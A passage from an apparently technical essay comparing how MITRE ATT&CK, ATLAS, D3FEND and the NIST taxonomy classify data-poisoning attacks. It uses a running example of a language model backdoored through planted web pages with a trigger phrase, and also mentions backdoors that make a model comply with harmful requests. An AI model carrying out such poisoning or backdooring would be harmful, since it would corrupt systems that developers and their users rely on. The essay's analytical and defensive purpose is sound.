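A correct reference to an ATT&CK entry can become wrong when ATT&CK changes. Until April 2026, TA0005 identified Defense Evasion, ATT&CK's tactic for avoiding detection, which included both hiding from security tools and disabling them. Before the change, D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* warned that many detection tools and reporting procedures would need adjusting.

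MITRE ATT&CK describes the split into Stealth and Defense Impairment as one of the biggest changes in version 19. Its current list of tactics shows that Stealth took over the identifier TA0005 and Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112.

Stealth is narrower than the old tactic. MITRE ATT&CK defines it as concealment "without modifying security controls or compromising collection and monitoring feeds". An intruder who marks files as hidden is using Stealth, while one who switches off the antivirus program is using Defense Impairment.

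ATLAS has not adopted ATT&CK's split of Defense Evasion. Its July 2026 release still has a tactic with that name, which MITRE last modified in April 2025, a year before the split. The tactic still refers to TA0005, so a reader who clicks on the reference arrives at a page headed "Stealth". The editors could have revised the tactic in one of ATLAS's monthly releases since the split. The D3FEND site has been updated unevenly. It gives TA0005 its new name and definition but still shows ATLAS's old wording on data poisoning.

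The mismatch is in scope as well as name. ATLAS defines Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by security software that uses AI, such as a malware filter. Before version 19, the ATT&CK tactic was broader and covered all security software.

An attacker can get a dangerous file past such a filter by disguising the file or by poisoning the filter's training data, and both serve the goal of the ATLAS tactic. Disguising the file is Stealth, because it leaves the filter unchanged. Poisoning damages the filter, so it fits Defense Impairment much better, which ATT&CK describes as breaking security tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening. The ATLAS reference leads to the Stealth page, which is the wrong page for poisoning. The relation has therefore changed from narrower to overlapping, although the ATLAS definition is the same as before.

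Keeping the poisoning under Stealth would put a filter that no longer works under a tactic whose stated goal includes "leaving defensive systems intact". The wording still permits that classification, because the attacker only supplies samples that look like all the others, and the vendor does the training, so the attacker never modifies a security control.

A link to an identifier that MITRE has reused can stay wrong for a long time, because it still opens a page and passes an automatic check for broken links. Withdrawn techniques are easier to handle. When MITRE withdraws a technique in favour of another, its release notes name the replacement, which a program can use to redirect old links. In version 19, for instance, the industrial technique Default Credentials was replaced by a sub-technique of Insecure Credentials. A missing identifier is also easier to notice. A team that searches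 the July ATLAS list for the old identifier for publishing poisoned datasets will see that it is gone.

Companies with their own mappings have faced the same problem. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, part of the manual for a security monitoring product, explains how customers can find the rules they had assigned to Defense Evasion and reassign them. The product no longer lets them choose tactics from version 18 or earlier. Reassigning a detection rule is usually straightforward. For example, a rule that looks for hidden files clearly belongs under Stealth. The ATLAS tactic is harder to reassign because it covers attacks of both kinds and needs a link to each new tactic. Each reference in the ATLAS tactics holds only one identifier, so MITRE would have to allow a list of identifiers or split the ATLAS tactic in two.

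Recording the ATT&CK version beside each identifier would be an easy improvement. "TA0005 in version 18" would still mean Defense Evasion, and a program could flag every reference whose target had changed since. The ATLAS project on GitHub already has a copy of ATT&CK Sync, which MITRE describes as a tool that helps organisations bring new ATT&CK versions into their own systems. It is unclear whether the ATLAS editors use it, but the state of this reference suggests that they have not used it here.

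### Moving links between tools

Analysts seldom read the ATLAS data files directly. They see the entries in other software, which receives them in standard formats. One is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a common format for exchanging threat reports, in which MITRE also publishes ATLAS. Another is the format of MISP, where a catalogue such as ATLAS becomes a "cluster" of entries. MISP's first ATLAS cluster lists MITRE as its author and MITRE's collection of STIX files as its source. A reference to ATT&CK would therefore have to be kept in two conversions, from the ATLAS data files to STIX and from STIX to the MISP format, before a MISP user saw it.

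The early MISP entry for AML.T0000 contains the ATLAS identifier, the URL of the ATLAS page and a label for the tactic, "mitre-atlas:reconnaissance". It has no ATT&CK identifier. A conversion may have dropped the reference, or MITRE may not have added it yet. The label's prefix distinguishes ATLAS's Reconnaissance tactic from ATT&CK's, but a program cannot tell from the label that the two are related.

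The "AML." prefix is easy to lose, and losing it can be worse than having no link, because the remaining number may identify a different ATT&CK tactic. ATLAS numbers its tactics in its own order, so AML.TA0005 is Execution, whereas TA0005 in ATT&CK is Stealth. Similarly, AML.TA0006 is Persistence, whereas TA0006 is Credential Access. If somebody tidies a spreadsheet by deleting "AML.", a poisoning attack filed under Persistence will appear under Credential Access, which covers password theft. Collection and Exfiltration have the same numbers in both catalogues, so checking only those two rows would not reveal the error.

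Labels on database fields can cause a similar mistake. Suppose a company's threat database has a field called "ATT&CK Technique", and an editor enters the URL of the ATLAS page on poisoning there because no other field fits better. A person who clicks the link will reach the right description, but a program that tallies the field's contents will either reject the entry or count data poisoning as an ATT&CK technique.

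MITRE could state the type of relation in either format. A later update to MISP's ATLAS cluster connects sub-techniques to their parents through a list of related entries, in which each connection has a type, here "subtechnique-of". The same list could connect an ATLAS technique to an ATT&CK technique with the type "narrower" or "overlapping", as long as the receiving software could process that type.

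STIX has two places for a link. The simpler is an external reference, which gives the name of a catalogue, an identifier and usually a URL. dogesec, a company that classifies some of its own research with ATLAS, describes ATLAS entries that carry their identifiers this way. Like the field in MITRE's own data, an external reference identifies the other entry without specifying how the two are related.

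The other place is a relationship object, a separate record that joins two entries and names the relation between them. The standard names include "derived-from", which would suit a technique that ATLAS inherited, and "duplicate-of", which would suit two entries that are still equal. Another, "related-to", is as vague as the label that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense gave its link from VERIS to Data Manipulation. STIX has no standard name for "narrower" or "overlapping". Publishers may add their own names, but other tools may ignore them. A safer choice is to use "related-to" and put the exact relation in the record's description, where at least a person can read it.

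The obstacle is therefore editorial, because somebody has to compare each pair of entries, decide how they are related and revisit the decision when either catalogue changes. This would take perhaps a day for the 14 tactics, but much longer for the more than one hundred ATLAS techniques, many of which, like AML.T0020, overlap with several ATT&CK entries. MITRE could reasonably start with the entries whose names match, since readers are most likely to assume those are the same.

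Even a precise link would give another developer little to act on after an attack like the running example. To search its own training data, the developer needs the addresses of the poisoned pages and the dates on which they contained the poison, because older or newer copies may be harmless. It also needs the trigger phrase to test models it has already trained. These details have to be in the threat report itself, because the identifier AML.T0020 is the same for every poisoning attack.

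## The NIST taxonomy and its correspondence with ATLAS

The NIST taxonomy has five identifiers for data poisoning, while ATLAS has one main entry, AML.T0020. NIST can make finer distinctions because it classifies a whole attack by several characteristics at once, such as what the attacker wants and what he controls, while ATLAS lists the steps he takes. NIST is therefore better than ATLAS at recording the purpose of a poisoning attack but worse at recording where it happened. An analyst who translates a NIST class into ATLAS usually cannot recover the original class from the ATLAS entry.

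### Classifying an attack by its dimensions

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack on five dimensions. The first is whether the target is predictive AI, which classifies or scores things, or generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The table applies all five dimensions to the running example, in which an attacker plants a backdoor in a language model by publishing web pages.

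| Dimension | Main values | The running example |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive or generative | Generative |
| Stage of the life cycle | Training or deployment | Training |
| Attacker's goal | Availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise or misuse | Integrity violation |
| Attacker's capability | Control of training data, the model, its source code or its inputs; permission to send queries; lack of control over labels | Control of some training data, and of the input if he enters the trigger himself |
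| Attacker's knowledge | White-box (full), grey-box (partial) or black-box (little or none) | Black-box |

An availability breakdown stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. An integrity violation makes the system perform badly in a way that suits the attacker, and a privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the model or its training data. Misuse applies only to generative AI and means getting around the protections a developer has built against harmful uses.

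The knowledge dimension matters because attackers with the same goal may need quite different methods. Suppose an attacker wants to ruin a classifier. With no knowledge of the model he can submit examples with wrong labels, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that this may take a large percentage of poisoned samples. With full knowledge he can calculate which samples would do the most damage. If *D* is the clean data, *P* the poisoned samples and *θ* the model's parameters, he looks for the *P* that solves

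max *A*(*θ*\*(*P*)), where *θ*\*(*P*) = argmin *L*(*D* ∪ *P*, *θ*).

The second expression represents the developer's training, which finds the parameters with the lowest loss *L* on the combined data. The first represents the attacker's choice of the poison that gives the resulting model the highest error *A*. To make this choice, the attacker has to work out how each possible choice of poison would affect the trained model, which is why this method may require access to the model and the training data. An attacker with partial knowledge can use their own substitute model for the calculation, and the resulting samples may also work on the real one.

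An ATT&CK or ATLAS technique has no field for any of this, but the NIST taxonomy has no equivalent of buying a domain or stealing a password. Vassilev and colleagues restrict it to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave attacks that resemble ordinary computer intrusions to existing security taxonomies. They also draw mostly on research literature, so the taxonomy can include a poisoning method that nobody has used against a real company.

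### The poisoning classes and their identifiers

The 2025 edition's index gives each class an identifier beginning with "NISTAML". It is divided first by type of AI, predictive or generative, and then by goal.

| Class | Identifier | Goals under predictive AI | Goals under generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label Poisoning | NISTAML.012 | Availability, integrity | Not listed |
| Data Poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Availability | Availability, integrity |
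| Clean-label Backdoor | NISTAML.021 | Integrity | Not listed |
| Backdoor Poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Integrity | Integrity, privacy |
| Targeted Poisoning | NISTAML.024 | Integrity | Integrity |

Several classes appear in more than one place, even though the numbering resembles a tree, with .01 for availability and .02 for integrity. Clean-label Poisoning, for example, has an availability number but is also listed under integrity. NISTAML.013 is more confusing. Its name in the index is "Data Poisoning", which sounds like the parent of all the others, but the chapter on predictive AI uses the same identifier for availability poisoning alone. A reader who finds "NISTAML.013" in an incident report cannot tell whether the writer meant availability poisoning or poisoning in general.

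The classes also overlap. Vassilev and colleagues write that researchers mostly study targeted poisoning in the clean-label setting, where the attacker cannot choose labels, because the attack is easy for someone who can. A typical targeted attack on a classifier therefore fits both .024 and .012. The index has no rule for whether to classify it by the attacker's goal or by his limitation, so the analyst has to decide.

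The attacker's goal is not always obvious either. Vassilev and colleagues include among the availability attacks one on detectors that monitor industrial machinery for sabotage. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent data because the machinery's normal readings drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining so that the detector later misses a real attack. This seems more like an integrity violation, since the detector keeps running and may handle everything else correctly. Subpopulation poisoning is another borderline case because it causes errors on a whole group of inputs, such as all records that share certain features, rather than on a few chosen inputs or on all of them. Vassilev and colleagues discuss it under targeted poisoning.

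The running example fits Backdoor Poisoning (NISTAML.023) quite well. Pretraining text has no labels, so the clean-label distinction doesn't apply, which may be why the generative AI index omits both clean-label classes. The definition of Backdoor Poisoning fits less well, because it describes a model that "misclassifies" inputs containing a trigger, and a language model that switches to German is not classifying anything. But the index also lists the class under generative AI, so it is clearly meant to cover generative models.

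A backdoor's payload can make the attacker's goal harder to record. Souly and colleagues called their gibberish backdoor a "denial-of-service" attack, which suggests availability, but the generative index lists backdoors only under integrity and privacy. Integrity is the better choice here because the backdoor doesn't affect ordinary use. Their other backdoor, which made a model comply with harmful requests, is harder to classify because its purpose is misuse, and the index lists only prompt injection under misuse.

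The following table compares the NIST class with the main ATLAS poisoning entry on the five properties.

| Property of the running example | Backdoor Poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Lost | In part |
| Mechanism | Kept | Kept |
| Delay | In part | Kept |
| Aim | Kept | Kept |
| What a defender can observe | Kept | In part |

The NIST taxonomy does not record where the poisoning happens, because "training data control" covers both an attacker who publishes web pages and an intruder who edits a company's folder. It records only part of the delay. It shows that the poison goes in during training and takes effect when someone uses the model, but not that the original page may be gone by then. It is better on what a defender can observe, since NIST discusses defences that examine the training data and the finished model. NIST also notes that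 checking the data works better when the poison makes up a relatively large fraction of it, which is a weakness here because 250 documents are a tiny fraction of a pretraining collection.

### From a tree in 2019 to "SI systems" in 2026

NIST's first attempt at a taxonomy looked more like ATT&CK. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft by NIST and MITRE staff (NISTIR 8269), arranged attack techniques in a tree. Poisoning was a branch of attacks on training and was either indirect or direct. Direct poisoning included injecting data, manipulating data and corrupting the learning logic, with separate branches for manipulating labels and inputs.

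The running example has no obvious place in this tree. The attacker injects new documents, and the tree lists injection only under direct poisoning. But he reaches the training set only through someone else's crawler, which seems indirect.

Even in 2019 the tree did not cover everything. Tabassi and colleagues recorded the attacker's knowledge in a separate branch, and made consequences a separate dimension alongside attacks and defences. Earlier surveys had treated consequences as part of the attacker's intent. Tabassi and colleagues separated the two because the outcome also depends on the defences and may differ from what the attacker wanted. This distinction is useful for poisoning, because an attacker who plants 100 documents and fails has the same intent as one who plants 250 and succeeds, but only the second has harmed anyone.

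NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 and replaced it with the first draft of AI 100-2, whose finished version Vassilev and colleagues published in 2024. The 2025 edition includes the index of identifiers and uses the attacker's goal as a main way of dividing attacks. By June 2025, Vassilev and colleagues had posted a notice of an error on the page where the index begins, to be addressed in a later revision. Anyone who cites an identifier should therefore name the edition.

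The next edition, newly numbered SP 2400-102, is still a draft. Vassilev and colleagues released it on November 9, 2026, for comment until December 18. Its abstract is nearly the same as the 2025 one and lists the same dimensions, with no mention of returning to a tree or switching to the steps of an intrusion. Classifying poisoning, the running example, would still require a stage, a goal, a capability and a level of knowledge. The immediate change for mappings is the publication number. A link that gives only "NIST AI 100-2" will lead to what NIST now calls a historical series, but the 2025 identifiers are safer to cite until the draft is final.

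The most visible change in the abstract is from "AI systems" to "SI systems", almost certainly because of the White House's executive order of September 29, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in reports and policy documents, but need not change older ones.

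"SI system" in the draft means the same as "AI system" in the 2025 edition for now, although the new name suggests a machine that surpasses people at everything. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* quotes the order's definition, under which SI means the technologies that US law already defines as artificial intelligence. That legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. It includes spam filters, so the new name alone doesn't remove them from NIST's coverage. The meaning may change, because the order also asks for a proposed new legal definition and an assessment of whether it should expand or replace the old one. The new name gives no reason to change the identifiers, since "AML" stands for adversarial machine learning.

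### One set of categories matched to both taxonomies

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), of Japan's AI Safety Institute and a related government agency, wrote *Securing AI Systems* for security staff without specialist knowledge of machine learning. It sorts attacks on AI by technical method into eleven types, labelled A to K. One table matches these types to NIST classes and another matches them to ATLAS techniques, so readers can use the types to compare NIST with ATLAS. The rows for data poisoning (type D) contain the following entries, with ATLAS techniques under their current names.

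| Taxonomy | Entries matched to "D: Data Poisoning" |
|---|---|
| NIST | All five poisoning classes listed above: NISTAML.012, .013, .021, .023 and .024 |
| ATLAS | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020); Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000); AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002); Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059); Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) |

The five NIST entries do not correspond one to one with the five ATLAS entries. The NIST entries are mostly alternatives, so an analyst would normally choose one for an attack. The ATLAS entries are steps or effects, and one attack may involve several. MITRE's case study of the corruption of the chatbot Tay, for example, lists three of the five.

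Neither table specifies the kind of relation between its entries, so the analyst has to infer it. AML.T0020 is the closest ATLAS entry to the category as a whole. When Kiribuchi and colleagues published their tables in June 2025, the definition of AML.T0020 was narrower and excluded .013, although both appear in the data poisoning rows. MITRE's July 2026 rewrite improved the correspondence.

Four of the NIST classes are now narrower than AML.T0020, while Backdoor Poisoning (.023) only overlaps with it. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a backdoor by modifying the learning algorithm's source code, particularly when a company outsources the model's training. They also discuss backdoors built into the model's structure. Neither method needs poisoned data, and both fit Poison AI Model better in ATLAS.

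Kiribuchi and colleagues list Poison AI Model under both data poisoning and model poisoning, which reflects the unclear line between the two in ATLAS. They also appear to match Publish Poisoned Datasets (AML.T0019) to model poisoning, which is hard to justify because the developer still trains the model. A security team that copied their data poisoning row into its own records would miss this entry, the closest in ATLAS to the attacker's first act in the running example.

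Some attacks have no counterpart in ATLAS at all. Kiribuchi and colleagues name five.

- Attribute inference, which means working out sensitive facts about people in the training data.
- Property inference, which means working out general features of the training data, such as the proportion of one group in it.
- Prompt stealing, which means recovering the prompt behind a model's output.
- Adversarial fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a harmful purpose, such as removing its safeguards.
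- Rowhammer, which means flipping bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring parts of it.

Only adversarial fine-tuning is close to data poisoning, because the attacker supplies training data. But he usually wants the resulting model for himself, whereas a poisoner wants someone else to train on his data unknowingly. The NIST table has no counterpart for adversarial fine-tuning either. The list describes ATLAS as of mid-2025, and MITRE has added many techniques since, so a team should check the current release before reporting any of these as a gap.

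### What a round trip loses

An analyst can test how much a mapping preserves by translating an entry into another taxonomy and back, then checking whether the original can be recovered. For example, a backdoor attack filed as NISTAML.023 becomes "D: Data Poisoning" in the scheme of Kiribuchi and colleagues. Someone given only that label would have to choose among all the NIST classes in that row to translate it back.

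Information theory measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If *n* equally likely classes map to one category, the colleague lacks log₂(*n*) bits. With four classes, he would lack 2 bits, because he could find the right class with two questions that each halve the list. The actual row has five classes (clean-label, data, backdoor and targeted poisoning, and Clean-label Backdoor), so the loss is log₂(5), or about 2.32 bits. Translating through AML.T0020 alone leaves the same five candidates.

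The equal weights are only an illustration, since nobody has counted how often each class occurs. With unequal probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the average loss is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

If 80% of a company's cases were backdoors (.023) and each of the other four classes made up 5%, the loss would fall to about 1.12 bits, because "backdoor" would usually be the right guess. The calculation also assumes that each attack belongs to exactly one class, which is not always true because .012 and .024 overlap.

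The number of bits lost also doesn't measure how much the loss matters. Not knowing whether the attacker controlled the labels may change little about how a developer cleans up, but a developer who doesn't know whether there was a trigger can choose a useless defence. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early method called RONI, which tests each training sample and discards it if adding it makes the model less accurate. This suits an attack that makes a spam filter less accurate. A backdoor sample need not lower accuracy on ordinary messages, so a developer who received only the label "data poisoning" and chose RONI could leave the backdoor in place.

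If the colleague also knew whether the attack needed a trigger, the average loss would drop from 2.32 bits to 1.35, still assuming equal weights. Two candidates (.021 and .023) would remain if it did, and three if it did not. For an attack on an image classifier, the analyst can record this in ATLAS by adding Insert Backdoor Trigger to AML.T0020. He cannot do so for the running example, because Insert Backdoor Trigger does not officially cover language models.

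Translating into NIST's taxonomy and back can also lose information. NIST has one class for reconstructing training data (NISTAML.032), to which Kiribuchi and colleagues match three of their own subtypes. Translating one of those subtypes into NIST and back therefore leaves three candidates, a loss of about 1.58 bits if all three are equally likely. Translation into NIST also drops any note that the poisoned data came from a public website, which ATLAS can record through its entry for published datasets.

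### Why the combinations do not fit a tree

MITRE could try to prevent the loss by giving Training Data Poisoning a sub-technique for each NIST class. This would work for the five classes, except where they overlap, but a system designed to rank risks shows that it would not work for the dimensions behind them.

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a tool that ranks attacks on a machine learning system by how much they should concern its owner. The owner fills in a questionnaire about the system with a particular attacker in mind, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. Some questions cover how feasible an attack would be, for example how easily the attacker could manipulate the model's inputs, and others cover how much harm a wrong answer, a leak or a slowdown would do. The tool converts the answers to numbers between 0 and 1 and combines them with success rates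 from published experiments to produce the ranking. The paper reports close agreement with experts across six applications, including an email security system.

The label "data poisoning" is too coarse for this purpose. An employee may be able to carry out poisoning that requires full knowledge of the model when a customer cannot, but both may find it easy to submit mislabelled examples. Shapira and colleagues therefore distinguish attacks by objective, stage, specificity (whether the attacker has particular inputs in mind), knowledge and mode of execution (digital or physical). The mode of execution matters for backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on face recognition that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers, so the attacker could activate the backdoor by walking past a camera, without access to the digital image.

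The number of combinations grows quickly with each added distinction. Poisoning always happens at the training stage, which leaves three objectives, two kinds of specificity, two modes of execution and, if we ignore partial knowledge, two levels of attacker knowledge. Recording these separately takes 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 values, while giving each combination its own sub-technique takes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 entries. Another two-way distinction, such as whether the attacker sees only the model's answers or also its confidence in them, brings the totals to 11 values and 48 sub-techniques.

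ATT&CK's design makes the choice harder because it has only two levels and each sub-technique has exactly one parent. If MITRE divided poisoning by goal, there would be no third level for the attacker's knowledge. MITRE could put the knowledge in the names, such as "black-box backdoor poisoning" and "white-box backdoor poisoning", but then anyone looking for all black-box poisoning would have to search every branch. If MITRE divided by knowledge first, backdoor poisoning would be spread across the branches instead.

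Many of the 24 combinations are arguably too rare or pointless to include in a catalogue, and ATT&CK's editors already merge variants that defenders would treat alike. But a merged entry can still need the detail that merging leaves out. For example, a team cannot tell from the identifier AML.T0020 whether an outsider could carry out the attack.

### The case for a few stable labels

Kiribuchi and colleagues think the NIST taxonomy already has too many classes. Model poisoning has three identifiers (.011, .026 and .051), depending on the type of system and the attacker's objective. They argue that Indirect Prompt Injection (.015) and Misaligned Outputs (.027) describe the same attacks in terms of different objectives. Their own scheme classifies attacks by method alone so that security staff can understand and apply it without reading the same attack description several times.

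This is a strong argument for anyone who has to label incidents under pressure. A developer who first finds suspicious documents in a training collection may know that somebody poisoned it but not why. The label "data poisoning" is then correct, and choosing any of NIST's finer classes would be a guess. Two analysts are also more likely to agree on one of eleven labels than on one of several overlapping classes. A company that counts its incidents over ten years needs the labels to keep the same meaning, which is difficult if they follow a taxonomy that has changed from a tree to an index and is about to have another edition.

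The argument supports a short list of labels, but it doesn't justify discarding the other information. Kiribuchi and colleagues themselves record attackers' capabilities, affected kinds of model and resulting harm alongside their eleven types. Their complaint about model poisoning is about NIST's practice of giving a combination of dimensions a new identifier, which can be avoided by recording each dimension in a separate field.

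For the running example, a report could give AML.T0020 as the label and add that the goal was an integrity violation, the attack used a trigger, the attacker needed no knowledge of the model, and the poison came from public web pages. The field for the poison's source would have to come from outside NIST's dimensions. A developer who has found a backdoor but not its source could enter "unknown" in that field and update it later without changing the label.

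## Linking poisoning to defences in D3FEND

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, suggests defences against an attack by comparing which parts of a computer each one acts on. For an attack that changes files, for example, it suggests defences that monitor, lock or restore files. This method produced 20 defences for ATT&CK's Data Manipulation technique, but none for ATLAS's main entry on data poisoning, because nobody had recorded which parts of a computer a poisoning attack acts on.

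### How shared artifacts connect attacks and defences

MITRE created D3FEND because buyers of security products could learn what a product claimed to stop but seldom how it worked. In *Toward a Knowledge Graph of Cybersecurity Countermeasures*, Kaloroumakis and Smith say their team reviewed more than 500 patents, which explain products in more detail than marketing material. The team began by asking a long list of questions about each product, but this took too much time. They then noticed that the type of data a product takes in was a key to how it works.

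D3FEND organises its catalogue around digital artifacts. A file, a password or a stream of network traffic becomes an artifact when an attacker or a defender interacts with it in any way. An artifact must exist in some form inside a computer or network, but it need not be observable. A password policy is within D3FEND's scope because it changes how computers are set up, but a security course for employees is not.

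MITRE's editors record which artifacts an attack touches and, separately, which artifacts a defence acts on. Software then infers the relation between the two. Suppose an attack "modifies" files, and File Integrity Monitoring, which checks files for unexpected changes, "analyzes" files. D3FEND infers that File Integrity Monitoring "may-detect" the attack. If *A*(*t*) is the set of artifacts that attack *t* touches, and *D*(*a*) is the set of defences that act on artifact *a*, the inferred defences are

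*I*(*t*) = ⋃ *D*(*a*), taken over every *a* in *A*(*t*).

If *A*(*t*) is empty, so is *I*(*t*), however many good defences exist.

Artifacts also form a hierarchy. An executable file is a kind of file, so every defence for files also covers executables. Some defences apply to executables but not to files in general, such as Dynamic Analysis, which runs a suspicious program in a sealed environment to see what it does.

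A "may-detect" link based on a shared artifact shows that the defence examines the right kind of object, but not that it would recognise the attack.

### The defences for Data Manipulation

In January 2025, the D3FEND graph for Data Manipulation (T1565), which uses MITRE ATT&CK's definition, had three artifacts. MITRE has released six versions of the underlying data since then, so the current list may differ.

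| Artifact | Link from the attack | Inferred defences |
|---|---|---|
| File | Modifies | Decoy File, File Analysis, File Encryption, File Eviction, File Integrity Monitoring, Local File Permissions, Remote File Access Mediation, Restore File |
| Executable File | May modify | The eight above, plus Dynamic Analysis, Emulated File Analysis, Executable Allowlisting, Executable Denylisting |
| Network Traffic | May modify | Client-server Payload Profiling, Network Traffic Community Deviation, Network Traffic Filtering, Network Traffic Signature Analysis, Per Host Download-Upload Ratio Analysis, Protocol Metadata Anomaly Detection, Remote Terminal Session Detection, User Geolocation Logon Pattern Analysis |

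Each artifact corresponds to one sub-technique. MITRE's *Stored Data Manipulation* links only to File, *Transmitted Data Manipulation* to Network Traffic, and *Runtime Data Manipulation* to Executable File. If an intruder edited a folder of training documents, an analyst should therefore look up *Stored Data Manipulation*, which gives only the eight file defences. The other twelve on the parent technique's list concern programs and network traffic.

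One of those twelve, User Geolocation Logon Pattern Analysis, might still help. It looks for logins from unusual places, so it could catch an intruder with a stolen password. But D3FEND links it to the attack because both involve network traffic, and would do the same for an attacker who never logged in.

Several of the eight file defences work well against the intruder. File permissions can stop most accounts from writing to the training folder, and a decoy file that no employee has reason to open can reveal someone looking around. Encryption is less useful, because an intruder using an employee's account can probably read and change whatever the employee can.

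The file defences do little against poisoned web pages, because the pages arrive through the approved crawler and a backup made after the crawl contains them too. T1565 was the wrong entry for this attack, and D3FEND's inference cannot correct that choice.

### The empty page for Poison Training Data

The D3FEND page for AML.T0020 still uses the entry's old name, Poison Training Data. In August 2026, MITRE noted there that the technique had no artifacts "(yet)" and invited readers to contribute some.

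MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log* gives no sign that this has changed. MITRE imported the ATLAS techniques in December 2025 and, on July 31, 2026, updated them to the June release of ATLAS. That release came just before MITRE rewrote the poisoning entry, which explains the old wording. At the end of November 2026, the latest listed version of D3FEND's data was 1.6.0, from August 31. Its notes mention new work on attacks against spacecraft but no artifacts for ATLAS.

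MITRE extended the website's inference feature to ATLAS entries in July, but the poisoning entry lacks the list of artifacts.

The pages for seven other ATLAS entries carry the same notice. Four cover poisoned or altered models and data: *Poison AI Model*, *Manipulate AI Model*, *Publish Poisoned Models* and the older entry for publishing poisoned datasets. A fifth, *Data*, covers compromised data sources. The other two cover hidden malware and finding out which categories a model can output. Eight entries out of more than a hundred are too few to show that all ATLAS entries lack artifact links, and a line in the March 2026 notes could mean that some techniques have them.

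MITRE's *D3FEND Ontology Resources* offers the inferred relations as a spreadsheet, in which an attack without artifacts, such as data poisoning, presumably has no rows. Someone using the spreadsheet to count defences per attack would get zero for data poisoning and might wrongly conclude that no defence exists.

### Which objects D3FEND would need

The running example involves a web page, a training set, the model's weights and the model's learned behaviour. Other poisoning attacks also change labels. D3FEND already has artifacts for some of the containers that hold such data. A November 2024 list from MITRE includes Database, Database File and Database Record, but not Dataset. The release notes since then include a taxonomy of data, added in April 2025, but no artifact for a training set or a model's weights.

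The table gives the nearest existing artifact for each object, and what ordinary tools such as network monitors and file scanners could observe.

| Object | Nearest artifact | What ordinary tools can observe | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source, such as a web page | Network Traffic, when the crawler downloads it | The download and the site's address | Whether the text is there to plant a behaviour |
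| Training set | File or Database | Which account added or changed a document, and when | Whether the document is harmful |
| Label | Database Record, if a database holds the labels | A change to an existing label | A label that was wrong from the start |
| Model weights | File | A change after the developer saved the file | A backdoor that training produced |
| Learned behaviour | None | The model's outputs, if the developer logs them | The planted behaviour, until someone enters the trigger |

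Ordinary tools can therefore observe most of the objects without seeing the poison in them.

The quickest fix would be to link the poisoning entry to File, since developers keep training text in files. D3FEND would then list the same eight defences as it does for Stored Data Manipulation. For poisoned web pages, this would arguably be worse than listing no defences, because a team could put all eight in place, mark poisoning as covered and still be exposed.

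A new artifact called Training Set would work better. MITRE could make it a kind of File, so that it kept the eight file defences, and link it to new D3FEND entries for defences that examine the text, such as a search for strings that recur in suspicious places. A single link from the poisoning entry to Training Set would then produce all the inferred relations.

Defences that examine the finished model are harder to link to poisoning this way, because the inference covers only artifacts that the attack entry names. MITRE could add the weights to the entry, although the attacker never handles them. Alternatively, it could use the "derived-from" relationship it added in March 2026 to record that the weights derive from the training set, and let the software follow that link. But the software would need a rule about when to stop. Companies derive reports, search indexes and much else from web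 pages, so following every such link would produce far too many suggested defences.

### The defences that ATLAS lists by hand

ATLAS editors link defences directly to attacks, without artifacts in between. PromptRiskDB counts six mitigations for the older version of the poisoning entry, including the AI Bill of Materials. That mitigation and two others in ATLAS deal with training data.

| Mitigation | What the defender does | What it acts on |
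|---|---|---|
| Sanitize Training Data | Filters incoming data and removes poisoned samples before training, and repeatedly if the model keeps learning | The training set |
| Maintain AI Dataset Provenance | Records where a dataset came from and every change made to it | The dataset's history |
| AI Bill of Materials | Lists everything that went into building the AI system | The record of its components, including datasets |

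Sanitising is the only one of the three that could remove the poison before training. PromptRiskDB's *Sanitize Training Data* also recommends a content policy that excludes unwanted material such as offensive language. Such a policy would have been appropriate for the chatbot Tay, whose users taught it abusive language. The policy would probably not catch a page that teaches a model to switch to German, since German text is neither offensive nor unusual on the web.

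The two record-keeping measures help after someone else has found the poison, though they do not detect it either. If a researcher reports a poisoned website a year after the crawl, the record of the data's source that PromptRiskDB's definition of dataset provenance calls for would show the developer whether its collection included that site. The bill of materials would show which models used the collection. D3FEND's eight file defences do not help in this way, because none of them tracks a document from the folder into a model.

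SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, also links defences to attacks by hand. In one of its poisoning entries, an attacker corrupts the data that a satellite's anomaly detector relies on, so that the detector later ignores an intrusion. The Aerospace Corporation's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022) pairs this entry with the countermeasure Machine Learning Data Integrity, whose description covers general degradation, targeted errors and backdoors.

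D3FEND could use these links. MITRE's *Mappings* lists three sets of mappings that its team made between D3FEND and other catalogues: ATT&CK's mitigations, NIST's security controls and a US defence agency's list of control requirements. It lists none for ATLAS's mitigations. Adding one would let a reader get from poisoning to a D3FEND defence through ATLAS, even with no artifacts on the attack's own page.

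### Unfinished work or a harder problem

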